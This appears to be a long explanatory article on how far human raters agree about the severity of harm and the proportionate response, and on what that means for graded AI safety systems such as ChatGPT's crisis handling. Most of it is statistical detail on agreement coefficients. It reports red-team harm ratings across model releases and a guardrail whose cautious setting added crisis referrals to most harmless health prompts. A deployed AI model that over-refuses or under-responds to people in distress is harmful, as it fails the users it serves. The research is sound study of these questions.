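# How far people agree on the severity of harm and on a proportionate response, and what disagreement means for AI safety systems

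## Graded safety systems and the human judgments behind them

A graded-response safety system chooses among several strengths of response, from doing nothing to the strongest measure it has, instead of only allowing or blocking. Social media companies use these systems for posts that break their rules, and hospitals use them for arriving patients. AI chatbots now have them for users in distress.

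Software often makes the individual decisions, but people define the grades, rate example cases and decide which response goes with each grade. The raters may be crowd workers, moderators, clinicians or members of the public, and they often disagree. Anyone who builds a system on their ratings has to choose how to handle the disagreement, even if only by ignoring it, because the system will still act one way or the other.

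### Three ladders

Facebook's penalties depend mostly on how many times a user has broken the rules. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, a first violation usually brings a warning, and from the second to the sixth the user temporarily loses some features, such as posting in groups. The seventh brings a one-day ban on creating content, and further violations lengthen the ban to three days, then seven, then thirty. Some violations bring heavier penalties sooner because they are more severe. Breaches of the policies on dangerous organizations or adult sexual exploitation can bring extra restrictions from the first violation, and under Meta's *Disabling accounts* a single post of child sexual exploitation content is enough to lose the account.

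Emergency departments grade patients on arrival. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US departments use that index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients who need a lifesaving intervention at once, and level 2 is for those at high risk of getting worse. The nurse sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by predicting how many kinds of resource (lab tests, imaging, intravenous fluids) the visit will take, so part of this severity scale is a forecast of the response. Nurses in crowded departments had also been grading patients by how many beds were free, so the association removed two questions from the latest edition.

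OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes ChatGPT's graded responses. The chatbot may suggest a helpline. It refuses requests for self-harm instructions and shows crisis resources instead. If an adult user has nominated a trusted person, automated monitoring can also pass a conversation to a small team of trained reviewers, who may send that person a short notice without any transcript. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that more than a million users a week discuss suicide or self-harm with ChatGPT, so software has to do nearly all of the first grading. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) admits that some content that should have been blocked was not, usually because the classifier (the program that grades content) underestimated how severe it was. This is under-response, which means acting more weakly than the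 reference judgment calls for, while over-response means acting more strongly.

### The running example

One example recurs throughout. A chatbot user writes that everyone would be better off without them, and a little later asks about the safety of a medicine. The chatbot knows nothing else about the user and can choose from five levels of response.

| Rung | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Answers the medicine question as usual |
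| 1 | Answers, and adds information about where to find support |
| 2 | Asks the user directly about their safety |
| 3 | Withholds the risky part of the answer and directs the user to crisis help |
| 4 | Brings in a human |

If a reply combines several of these, its rung is the strongest one it contains. The order is a convention, and a reader could disagree with it, because some users would find a blunt question about suicide more intrusive than a reply that leaves out a detail about a drug.

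The rungs have counterparts in real systems and in research. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail, a program that checks a chatbot's reply before the user sees it. It can pass the reply, add a line recommending professional help, or replace the reply, with or without crisis resources. Rung 2 matches a standard in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), which counts it as potentially harmful for a chatbot to detect signs of risk and not ask about them. Rung 3 resembles safe completion, described in OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), where the model refuses the unsafe part of a request and answers the rest with care. Trusted Contact is a version of rung 4, though only for people who set it up in advance.

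Existing scales grade this user differently. The test in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) uses levels adapted from the Columbia scale, a standard instrument for rating suicide risk. It counts a user's statement that they would be better off dead as passive ideation, the lowest level. *Beyond the Flag* (2026) has a four-level scale with passive ideation on the second level and talk of methods or means on the third, so the grade depends on why the rater thinks the user is asking about the medicine. Lyu and colleagues' guardrail treats any question about medication quantities as a crisis signal and assigns it the highest level. That rule would cover a user who asks how many tablets are safe, but not one who asks whether the drug is safe while breastfeeding.

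### From one rating to a working system

Several people contribute to a judgment before it affects a user. Somebody selects a case and decides how much of the conversation to show a rater, who grades it on a scale that other people wrote. The rater or a fixed rule then assigns a response. If several people rated the case, an aggregation rule combines their answers into one label, such as the majority answer or the most severe one. Developers train a system on these labels or test it against them.

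Bentley and colleagues went through nearly the whole chain. They simulated 90 conversations, with one language model playing the user and another playing the chatbot. Three clinicians read each conversation separately and rated the chatbot on five dimensions, such as whether it noticed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The worst thing the chatbot did on a dimension fixed its rating there. The clinicians also graded the simulated user's suicide risk, from none to imminent, as a separate question. That made 450 combined labels for the chatbots' conduct. All three clinicians agreed on 336 of them, and on 113 the majority outvoted one colleague. On the one label where all three differed, the researchers took the psychologist's rating. They then tested an automated judge, a language model with the same rating form, against the result. So for a quarter of the labels in that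 comparison, the view of a licensed clinician had dropped out before the test began. (The researchers also compared the judge with the clinicians one by one, which brings the dissent back in.)

OpenAI uses human judgments in both training and testing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the detailed guides to good and bad model behavior that serve as the company's written standard. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice. The experts who scored responses agreed on whether a response was desirable 71 to 77% of the time.

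The rule for combining raters' judgments can affect the results considerably. Lyu and colleagues had two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology mark 94 user messages independently, using the same instructions. The trainees differed on 52 messages, and for those the more experienced trainee's answer became the reference label. That trainee marked the check for crisis resources as relevant to 18 messages, while the other marked it as relevant to 26. Using the other trainee's marks would therefore increase the number of crisis cases by almost half.

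### Severity, likelihood and response strength

Severity is how bad a harm is, or would be if it happened. Likelihood is how probable the harm is. The European Commission's *Article 3*, part of the EU's AI Act, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A risk level such as low, moderate, high or imminent also combines the two, in a single word. Response strength is how forceful the intervention is. A proportionate response is no stronger and no weaker than the case warrants by some stated standard, and theories differ on what that standard should be.

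Two raters judging the running example might agree that a fatal overdose is about the worst outcome there is but disagree about how likely it is. One thinks it very unlikely because the user expressed a low mood and then asked an ordinary question, while the other thinks the user may be looking for a method. Another pair might both call the risk moderate but disagree about the response. One wants rung 3 because an answer that helps someone overdose cannot be taken back, while the other wants rung 2 because a person who meets a refusal may stop talking. Raters can also disagree about the risk and choose the same rung.

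The labels on real scales blur these distinctions. *Beyond the Flag* calls its four grades severity levels, but the feared outcome, death, is much the same at every level. The grades differ mostly in how close the person seems to be to an attempt, which is nearer to likelihood. Lyu and colleagues' clinicians separated severity from response more carefully in one case. They decided that when a user shows both high distress and trouble functioning, the reply should use stronger language but the severity grade should not change.

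Across the 94 messages, the two clinicians agreed on the crisis type for 81 and on crisis resources for 80, but on the severity grade for only 59. The gap is partly due to the format, because two people are more likely to match by chance on the yes-or-no question about crisis resources than on a five-level severity scale. A coefficient that allows for chance gives similar agreement for severity (0.51) and crisis resources (0.59), and higher agreement for crisis type (0.79). Most of the severity disagreements were small, with 89 of the 94 pairs of grades within one level of each other, but one level can decide whether a system offers a referral or blocks the reply.

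Even full agreement on how severe a harm is does not determine the response. *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* (Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) compares how several professions use severity. Courts tie it to the size of the punishment, while police dispatchers tie it to the speed of the response. OpenAI's policy similarly distinguishes between two kinds of case in which a life may be at stake. In August 2025 the company said that human reviewers might refer an imminent threat to someone else's life to the police, but that it was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy.

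### Four sources of disagreement

The simplest source of disagreement between raters is careless error. A tired rater misses the first message or clicks the wrong box, and would correct the grade on a second look.

When a case leaves out context, raters fill the gap with different guesses. A rater who sees only the medicine question has no reason to worry, but OpenAI points out that a request that looks ordinary on its own can mean something else after earlier signs of distress.

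Two people can see a case alike and still grade it differently because they use the scale differently. One may reserve "high" for emergencies or read a definition more broadly. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research in which more experienced nurses tended to grade patients as less urgent than they were, while less experienced nurses tended to grade them as more urgent. Differences in how the nurses used the scale may partly explain this pattern.

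Raters who agree on the facts and use the same scale can still disagree because they weigh the outcomes differently. One may care most about preventing a death, while another gives more weight to privacy or to an adult's right to a straight answer.

The usual way to reduce rating errors is to add raters, and this works. Suppose three raters answer a yes-or-no question on which they would all agree after reflection, and each independently makes a mistake 10% of the time. The majority is wrong in 2.8% of cases. With seven raters, it is wrong in about 0.3%.

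Now suppose no rater makes a mistake, and 60% of competent clinicians want rung 3 for the running example while 40% want rung 2. Three clinicians picked at random will produce a majority for rung 2 about 35% of the time. A thousand will almost always produce a majority for rung 3, but 40% of clinicians will still think that response is wrong. Adding raters measures the split more precisely but doesn't reduce it. If the developer then treats the 40% as noise, the chatbot will respond to every such user as the majority prefers, and the label won't show that any competent clinicians disagreed.

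A single value choice can change how a guardrail handles most messages. Lyu and colleagues had to decide what their guardrail should do with facts it could not determine from a message, such as how distressed the user was, and they had it assume the more cautious value. They tested it on 500 health prompts from a test of excessive refusal, which were borderline in wording but mostly judged harmless by other safety models. Only 56 replies went through unchanged, and most of the rest gained a referral line. When the researchers recalculated with the same facts and rules but treated undetermined facts as no cause for concern, 471 went through unchanged. The gap would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, and part of it may come from an extraction prompt that did not make clear when to answer "none" and when "undetermined." The clinicians saw how often the cautious policy over-responded and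 still kept it. Someone who minds over-response more could choose the other policy from the same figures without making a mistake.

When two raters give different scores, somebody has to go back to them to find out which of the four sources produced the difference. This usually removes careless errors, and a case is contested if competent raters still disagree afterwards. In Lyu and colleagues' pilot, every disagreement over crisis resources was about definitions, including whether harm to oneself covers self-injury without any wish to die. One clinician settled that question with a written rule that a reply to someone who self-injures must include a crisis number. In clarifying the scale's wording, the clinician also decided that sending a hotline number to people who may not need one is an acceptable drawback.

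## How agreement on a graded scale is measured

Researchers usually begin with a single number for how far the ratings agree, because going back to raters takes time. Statisticians have devised many such numbers, called agreement coefficients. According to ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, agreement in a single dataset can range from "poor" to "almost perfect" depending on the coefficient. A researcher who wants to defend a rating scheme can therefore choose a coefficient that makes agreement look high.

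### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of cases that two raters grade the same. With three or more raters, we can either count the cases on which all of them agree or compare the raters two at a time. Bentley and colleagues' three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of their labels, but comparing them in pairs gives 83% agreement, because a two-to-one split still contains one pair who agree.

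Some of this agreement is luck. Two people who answer a yes-or-no question by tossing coins will match half the time. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a coefficient, kappa, that subtracts an estimate of the luck:

κ = (P − C) / (1 − C)

Kappa is (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the share of cases on which two raters agree and C is the share on which they would be expected to agree by chance. C is calculated by multiplying, for each grade, the shares of cases that the two raters give that grade, and then adding the products. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings* gives an example in which two raters sort 100 subjects into two categories and agree on 75 of them. One rater puts 55% of the subjects in category 1 and the other puts 40% there, so C is 0.55 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.60 = 0.49, and kappa is (0.75 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or about 0.51. Kappa is 1 when the raters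 always agree, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often.

The meaning of "chance" is not obvious here, since nobody observed whether the raters were guessing. AgreeStat objects that Cohen's product is a probability of agreement only if the two ratings are independent, which they rarely are when two competent people look at the same case. It is safer to read C as a baseline. Kappa then compares the raters' agreement with that of two people who give the same grades in the same proportions without reading the cases.

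### Near misses

Plain kappa ignores the order of the grades. Suppose raters A and B each place four conversations on the five-rung ladder of chatbot responses, from 0 (answer as usual) to 4 (bring in a human). A chooses rungs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and B chooses 1, 2, 3 and 4, always one rung higher. Raw agreement is 0. Rungs 1, 2 and 3 each account for a quarter of each rater's choices, so chance agreement, C, is 3 × 1/16 = 0.1875, and kappa is −0.1875 / 0.8125, or about −0.23. A negative kappa means that agreement is worse than chance, yet both raters put the conversations in the same order, and their rank correlation is 1.

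Cohen's weighted kappa (1968) gives partial credit for near misses. With quadratic weights, the most common choice, the credit for a pair of grades i and j on a scale with q grades is:

w = 1 − (i − j)² / (q − 1)²

On five rungs, a miss by one rung earns 0.94 of full credit, a miss by two earns 0.75, and a miss by four earns nothing. Putting weighted agreement in place of P and C gives quadratically weighted kappa, which simplifies to:

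κw = 1 − D / E

D is the average squared gap between the two raters' grades for the same case. E is the average squared gap when every grade from A is paired with every grade from B, regardless of case. For the two raters who are always one rung apart, D is 1 and E is 3.5, so weighted kappa is about 0.71. AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Ordinal, Interval and Ratio Data* warns that plain kappa can dramatically understate agreement on ordered categories, and these two raters are an extreme example.

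But the score depends heavily on the choice of weights. If credit falls in proportion to the gap instead of its square (linear weights), the same two raters score 0.33. *The Dependence of Chance-Corrected Weighted Agreement Coefficients on the Power Parameter* (van Oest, 2023) analyzes how a broad class of coefficients changes with the power to which the gap is raised. *Detection of grey zones in inter-rater agreement studies* gives an example in which three coefficients, each with two sets of weights, produce six values from 0.67 to 0.88 for one table of ratings.

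Quadratic weights suit a scale on which a two-step mistake is four times as bad as a one-step mistake, wherever on the scale it happens. That's a strong assumption for a chatbot, because one step can be a small change, such as adding a helpline number to an ordinary answer, or a large one, such as sending the conversation to a stranger. Cohen allowed researchers to set their own weights, so a developer could make some one-step mistakes count more than others.

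### Many raters and missing ratings

Cohen's formulas are for two raters who grade everything. Content moderation data seldom look like that, because a large pool of people share the work and each rates a fraction of the cases. Krippendorff's alpha, from the field of content analysis, handles any number of raters and any pattern of missing ratings. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as:

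α = 1 − D / E

Here D is the average disagreement between different raters' grades for the same case, and E is the average disagreement between any two grades in the dataset, regardless of rater or case. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when two grades for the same case differ, on average, as much as two grades picked at random.

How disagreement is calculated in this formula depends on the type of scale. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. For evenly spaced grades, the disagreement is the square of the gap between them. For ordered grades with unknown spacing, it depends on how many ratings lie between the two grades. The researcher adds up the ratings at both grades and at every grade in between, subtracts half the combined count for the two end grades, and squares the result. In Krippendorff's example, four observers rate twelve items, with some ratings missing,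 and alpha is 0.74 for unordered categories, 0.82 for ordered grades and 0.85 for evenly spaced ones. A published alpha is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which version they used.

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, treats grades as numbers and splits their variance into parts. Some grades differ because the cases differ. Some differ because one rater is harsher than another across the board. The residual covers everything else, including raters who react differently to particular cases. In ten Hove and colleagues' notation, the ICC for absolute agreement is:

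ICC = case variance / (case variance + (rater variance + residual variance) / k)

The number k is 1 for the reliability of a single rater, and the number of raters for the reliability of their average. Leaving out the rater variance gives the consistency ICC, which ignores steady differences in harshness between raters. For A and B, whose ratings are one rung apart, the consistency ICC is 1, while the absolute-agreement ICC for a single rater is 0.77.

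*Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out that consistency is enough for ranking cases and picking the top few, but that selecting cases above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Graded-response systems act at fixed levels. If the response at rung 4 is to call a human, B would call one for the last of the four conversations and A never would, so a consistency ICC overstates their agreement.

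| Measure | What it helps to find out | Value for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | How often do two raters give the same grade? | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | How much more often do they match than if they had graded without reading the cases? | −0.23 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | How small are their misses, with large ones counting far more than small ones? | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (ordered grades) | How small are the disagreements about one case, next to the differences across the whole dataset? | 0.73 |
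| ICC, absolute agreement, one rater | How much of the variation in single grades comes from the cases? | 0.77 |
| ICC, consistency, one rater | How much would come from the cases if steady harshness didn't matter? | 1 |

### Rare grades

Most messages to chatbots and posts on social networks are harmless, so the severe grades are rare. This rarity has a large effect on kappa.

Suppose two raters read 100 conversations and decide whether each one should go to a human. They disagree on 10, with each rater saying yes to 5 that the other says no to, so raw agreement is 90%. If they both say yes to 45 of the remaining 90 and no to the other 45, each rater says yes half the time, C is 0.50 and kappa is 0.80. If they instead both say yes to 5 of the 90 and no to 85, each rater says yes to 10 conversations in total, C is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls to 0.44.

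Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the drop in kappa reflects a real change in how often the raters agree that a conversation needs a human. If one rater says it does, the other agrees 90% of the time when 45 conversations clearly need a human, but only 50% of the time when 5 do. This difference matters for staffing the review team.

However, the drop does not mean the raters have become worse. If each rater independently makes a mistake on 5% of cases, kappa will be about 0.81 when half of all cases really need a human, but about 0.45 when only one in twenty does. Comparing kappas from two datasets therefore requires knowing how common each grade is in both. A test set with many severe cases will usually produce a higher kappa than live traffic. The ICC has a similar weakness. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*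 (Koo and Li, 2016) notes that a low value may only mean that the cases were too alike.

The statistician Kilem Gwet designed a coefficient called AC1 to avoid the paradox. It has the same form as kappa with a different estimate of chance. If π is the share of all ratings at a given grade, then:

C = Σ π(1 − π) / (q − 1)

When yes and no are equally common, the chance agreement used in AC1 is 0.50 and AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa. When yes makes up 10% of ratings, that chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 rises to 0.88 while kappa falls to 0.44. The two also differ on real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, pairs of clinicians diagnosed personality disorders, and for one pair's ratings of schizoid personality disorder, kappa was 0.57 and AC1 was 0.76.

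AC2 extends AC1 to ordered grades. It replaces raw agreement with weighted agreement, Pw, and adjusts the chance term to match, in a form that the code in *AGREE.COEFF2.R* follows:

AC2 = (Pw − Cw) / (1 − Cw), where Cw = T × Σ π(1 − π) / (q(q − 1))

T is the sum of all the weights in the q-by-q table. AC2 measures how closely two raters' grades match overall, after a correction for chance that shrinks when one grade dominates. For A and B, whose grades are one step apart, AC2 with quadratic weights is 0.77, similar to the other coefficients that give partial credit.

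When one grade dominates, AC2 can be far too high. Suppose two raters use a five-level scale without looking at the cases, and each gives the lowest grade to a random 90% and the next grade up to the other 10%. Their grades contain no information about any case, and alpha would be close to 0, but AC2 with quadratic weights would be 0.99. The raters match most of the time because the lowest grade is so common, the weights give nearly full credit when they differ by one level, and the correction for chance agreement is very small.

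### Harm ratings across eight model releases

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026), a study from the data-labeling company Appen, shows the two kinds of coefficient diverging on real safety ratings for five of the eight models tested. For the study, 26 red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) wrote 726 prompts about illegal activity, disinformation and unethical behavior. The researchers gave the prompts to four AI models and later to their four successors. Annotators who did not know which model had produced a response rated its harmfulness from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings.

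| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings at the lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% |

Going by AC2, the annotators agreed better about Claude Sonnet 3.5 than about Pixtral 12B. Going by alpha, they agreed much worse.

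Ford and colleagues explain the gap by the size of the disagreements. For the Claude models and GPT-5, annotators who differed mostly chose neighboring grades, which AC2 counts as partial agreement. This probably explains part of the gap, but the ordered version of alpha also counts near misses as partial agreement, and Ford and colleagues do not say which version they used. The rarity of harmful responses probably explains much of the rest, because 89% of ratings were at the lowest grade, which left little variation for the annotators to agree about.

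Rarity alone can't explain the table either, because GPT-4o had an alpha of 0.94 with about as many ratings at the lowest grade as Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o's harmful responses tended to be plainly harmful. About 9% of its ratings were in the top two grades, compared with 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Many of its harmless responses were also easy to grade, since annotators marked the response as a flat refusal in 63% of its ratings.

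Van Doren and Ford (2025), in *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models*, reported the first half of the project and suggested that agreement about Claude Sonnet 3.5 was low because it refused so often. The counts in the later paper suggest otherwise, since refusals made up 13% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's ratings and 63% of GPT-4o's. The earlier paper also gave an alpha of about 0.80 for all four models together. Pooling raises alpha because it mixes harmless responses from one model with extremely harmful ones from another, which annotators easily tell apart. The pooled figure alone would therefore make the ratings look dependable throughout.

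Which coefficient to trust depends on what the ratings are for. The AC2 of 0.96 is good evidence that a second annotator would seldom be far from the first on a Claude response. The alpha of 0.28 suggests that the ratings are a poor guide to which of Claude's responses were worse than the others. Alpha therefore matters more to someone training a classifier to catch a careful model's rare failures, because the classifier has to learn that difference from the ratings.

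### Averaging several raters

If single ratings are unreliable, a team can collect several for each case and average them. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this helps. If r is the reliability of one rater, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

It follows from the ICC. Averaging leaves the case variance alone and divides the rest by k.

In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions*, three raters scored chatbots' answers to questions about spinal surgery. For patient safety, the ICC of a single rater was only 0.246. The formula predicts 3 × 0.246 / (1 + 2 × 0.246), or 0.49, for the average of three, and the study reports 0.494. Ten such raters would reach about 0.77. (How many a test needs depends on what it is meant to detect, which is a matter for the section on testing.)

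The formula assumes that raters' errors are independent, so it does not hold when errors have a common cause. If every rater sees the medicine question without the earlier message, they will probably all grade the conversation too low, and their average will be stable but also too low. Similarly, if all the raters grade more harshly than the written standard requires, averaging their grades will not remove the harshness they share.

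A reliable average does not mean that the raters agree with each other. If a single rater's reliability is only 0.05, the average of a hundred raters still has a reliability of 0.84. The average can also be a response that no rater chose. If half the raters choose rung 1 for the running example and half choose rung 3, the mean is rung 2.

The higher figure applies only if the system uses the average rating. Koo and Li tell researchers to report single-rater reliability when one person's rating will be the basis for action, even if several people took part in the study. The single-rater figure is therefore the right one for a moderator who works alone.

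### The usual cut-offs

Papers often translate a coefficient into a word such as "substantial" or "good," using one of a few published scales. J. Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed theirs for kappa in 1977, and *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that they admitted the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide. Domenic Cicchetti published a scale for psychological tests in 1994, and medical researchers now use it too, as in *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, a study of heel fractures. Krippendorff's textbook on content analysis gives the usual limits for alpha, and Koo and Li proposed bands for the ICC.

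| Scale | Bands |
|---|---|
| Landis and Koch | Up to 0.20 slight, 0.21–0.40 fair, 0.41–0.60 moderate, 0.61–0.80 substantial, above that almost perfect |
| Cicchetti | Below 0.40 poor, 0.40–0.59 fair, 0.60–0.74 good, 0.75 and above excellent |
| Krippendorff's textbook | 0.80 and above reliable, 0.667–0.80 fit for tentative conclusions only |
| Koo and Li | Below 0.5 poor, 0.5–0.75 moderate, 0.75–0.9 good, above 0.9 excellent |

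A coefficient of 0.78 is thus substantial, excellent, good, or fit only for tentative conclusions, depending on the scale. For example, the patient-safety scores in the surgery chatbot study had a three-rater average coefficient of 0.494, which the study called poor, following Koo and Li, but which would have been fair on Cicchetti's scale.

Researchers also apply the scales to coefficients they were not made for. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, values of kappa and AC1 are not comparable, so Landis and Koch's labels don't suit AC1. On Landis and Koch's scale, the agreement about Claude Sonnet 3.5 would be "fair" by its alpha and "almost perfect" by its AC2.

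Small studies estimate the coefficient less precisely. Koo and Li recommend applying the bands to the whole confidence interval. In their example, with three raters and 30 subjects, an ICC of 0.93 has an interval from 0.88 to 0.97, so the result should be described as "good to excellent" rather than "excellent."

A more fundamental objection is that none of the scales accounts for the consequences of a wrong rating. A reliability of 0.7 might be enough for comparing two chatbots' average scores over thousands of replies, but it could be much too low for deciding whether to show one person's private conversation to a reviewer.

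### Agreement at the threshold

A graded-response system changes its behavior at certain points on the scale, and raters can agree well everywhere except at those points. For example, two raters might place 100 conversations on the five-rung ladder. They both put 40 at rung 0, 20 at rung 1 and 20 at rung 2. The other 20 are serious. Both raters put eight of these at rung 3 and two at rung 4, but they disagree on the last ten. For five of those, the first rater chooses rung 3 and the second chooses rung 4, and for the other five the choices are reversed.

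Raw agreement is 90%, kappa is 0.86, and quadratically weighted kappa is 0.97, which falls in the top category of every scale in the table of cut-offs. But in 12 conversations at least one rater wanted to bring in a human, and the raters agreed on only 2 of those. Kappa for this yes-or-no decision is 0.23. The coefficients for the whole scale are high because most of the conversations were easy, and because a disagreement between rungs 3 and 4 counts no more than one between rungs 0 and 1.

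This can be fixed by reducing the scale to two categories at each point where the response changes, and measuring agreement there. Raw agreement is not a good enough measure, since it is still 90% at the rung-4 threshold. How often the second rater confirms the first is more informative. Each rater called for a human seven times, and the other agreed in two of those cases.

Some of Ford and colleagues' results depend on a threshold of this kind. Alongside a statistical model of the full five-point ratings, they report an attack success rate, which counts every rating above 1 as a success for the attacker. The annotators disagreed most often about whether a response was a 1 or a 2. By attack success rate, GPT-5 did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4o (27% against 19%). If only ratings of 3 ("moderately harmful") or higher count as successes, the published ratings give 13% for GPT-5 and 15%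 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 looks slightly safer.

Different people rated the two generations of models, so part of the reported rise may be because the second group was more willing to call a response mildly harmful. The Qwen models' share of "mildly harmful" ratings fell slightly between the generations, which is some evidence against a general shift in how people rated. GPT-5's AC2 of 0.93 doesn't show whether there was such a shift, because it hardly depends on whether annotators can tell a 1 from a 2.

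## Agreement on the severity of toxic and harmful content

People who rate online content agree fairly well on which content is harmless, but much less on how bad the rest is. The earlier evidence comes from research on abusive comments, and the more recent evidence comes from datasets that developers use to make chatbots safer.

### Abusive comments

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, asked crowd workers whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages contained a personal attack or harassment. At least ten people judged each of 115,737 comments. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, well below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff sets in his textbook for even tentative conclusions. Agreement was this low even though the researchers had tested several wordings of the question, kept the one that raters agreed on most, and removed workers who did badly on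 test questions.

Attacks are rare, which lowers alpha. The researchers added many comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, but the majority of raters still saw an attack in only 11.7% of the comments. If the share of individual "attack" ratings was about the same, an alpha of 0.45 means that two raters gave the same answer about 89% of the time, but when one saw an attack, the other agreed only about half the time. In a random sample of Wikipedia comments, only 0.9% were attacks, so alpha for ordinary comments would probably be lower.

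Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021) recruited 17,280 crowd workers in the US for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. Five workers rated each of 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic." All five gave the same rating to only 15% of the comments.

That figure understates agreement. If each rater independently had a 70% chance of choosing the most common grade, all five would choose it only 17% of the time. The comments were also unusually hard to grade. In a pilot, Kumar and colleagues grouped comments by their score from Perspective, a Google classifier that estimates how likely people are to find a text toxic. Raters agreed 90% of the time on the lowest-scoring comments and 80% on the highest-scoring ones, but only 65 to 68% on those scoring from 0.5 to 0.8. The researchers then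 drew half of the final dataset from that range.

Almost all of the comments that all five raters agreed on were rated "not at all toxic". That was the median rating for 53% of the comments, and all five agreed on 28% of those, or about 15% of the whole dataset. Allowing for rounding, that leaves at most about 1% of comments on which all five chose the same higher grade. Only 8% of comments had a median of "very" or "extremely" toxic, and raters might have agreed more often on those grades if the dataset had included more such comments.

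Most of the disagreements were small. The researchers numbered the grades from 0 to 4 and calculated the variance of the five ratings for each comment. The median was 0.8, the variance of four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "moderately toxic". They describe a variance of 3 or more as widespread disagreement, and 7.5% of comments reached that level. But four ratings of "not at all toxic" and one of "extremely toxic" have a variance of 3.2, so for some of these comments, only one person may have disagreed with the rest.

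Raters also disagreed about what was wrong with a comment. When all five raters considered a comment toxic to some degree, they chose the same set of categories, such as insult, threat or profanity, only 0.4% of the time. If a system responded more strongly to threats than to insults, its response would depend heavily on who rated the comment.

### Severity labels for chatbots

Datasets for chatbot safety often start with a yes-or-no label. In *BeaverTails* (2023), crowd workers labeled 99,734 question-answer pairs as safe or unsafe, with an average of 3.34 workers per pair. They agreed on this label 82% of the time, but on which of two answers was less harmful only 61% of the time.

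About 45% of the safety labels were "safe," so two raters would agree on about 51% of the labels by chance, and on 50% of choices between two answers. If both observed agreement rates compare raters two at a time, correcting them for chance as kappa does gives about 0.63 for the safety label and 0.22 for the comparison. Agreement on the comparison is probably low partly because many of the paired answers were about equally harmful. Still, a second rater would reverse 39% of the choices that a developer uses when training a chatbot on these comparisons.

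*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) added three severity levels to a dataset of 265,000 question-and-answer pairs. Minor harm needs only simple personal measures, moderate harm requires a government or professional agency to step in, and severe harm requires national or international resources. Because these definitions set severity partly by the response required, researchers can't use the labels to test whether people who agree on the harm also agree on what to do about it. Severe harm must also affect groups, so an answer that helped one person take a fatal overdose would count as moderate.

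Even a careful rater could have trouble applying this standard. In one example from the guidelines, an answer tells a student to beat up a classmate with an iron rod. The guidelines classify the harm as minor because the answer may cause "minor to moderate injuries" that are unlikely to threaten the victim's life. Elsewhere, they list moderate injuries under moderate harm.

A quality team, a project manager and researchers checked the work of 28 full-time annotators. Raw agreement between these groups was 84 to 88%, with no separate figure for severity. People working alone would probably agree less. In an earlier project, Ji and colleagues had found that annotators were inconsistent even after extensive training, so this time GPT-4 suggested labels and gave its reasons before the annotators decided. Two annotators could therefore agree because both accepted GPT-4's suggestion. The researchers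 also sent batches back for relabeling if too many labels failed a check.

A classifier the researchers trained on these labels gives indirect evidence that severity was harder to judge than safety. It caught 94% of the unsafe pairs. When it also had to identify the severity level, it found 85% of moderate cases, 64% of severe ones and only 47% of minor ones. Inconsistent labels could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of minor and severe training examples.

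Some disagreements come from the labeling rules rather than the raters. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes relabeling part of this dataset under a different standard, which changed some of the labels. Most of the changes involved borderline answers that gave dangerous facts in a neutral tone. The original annotators had judged whether the answer neutralized the risk, while the new standard was whether it could help someone do harm.

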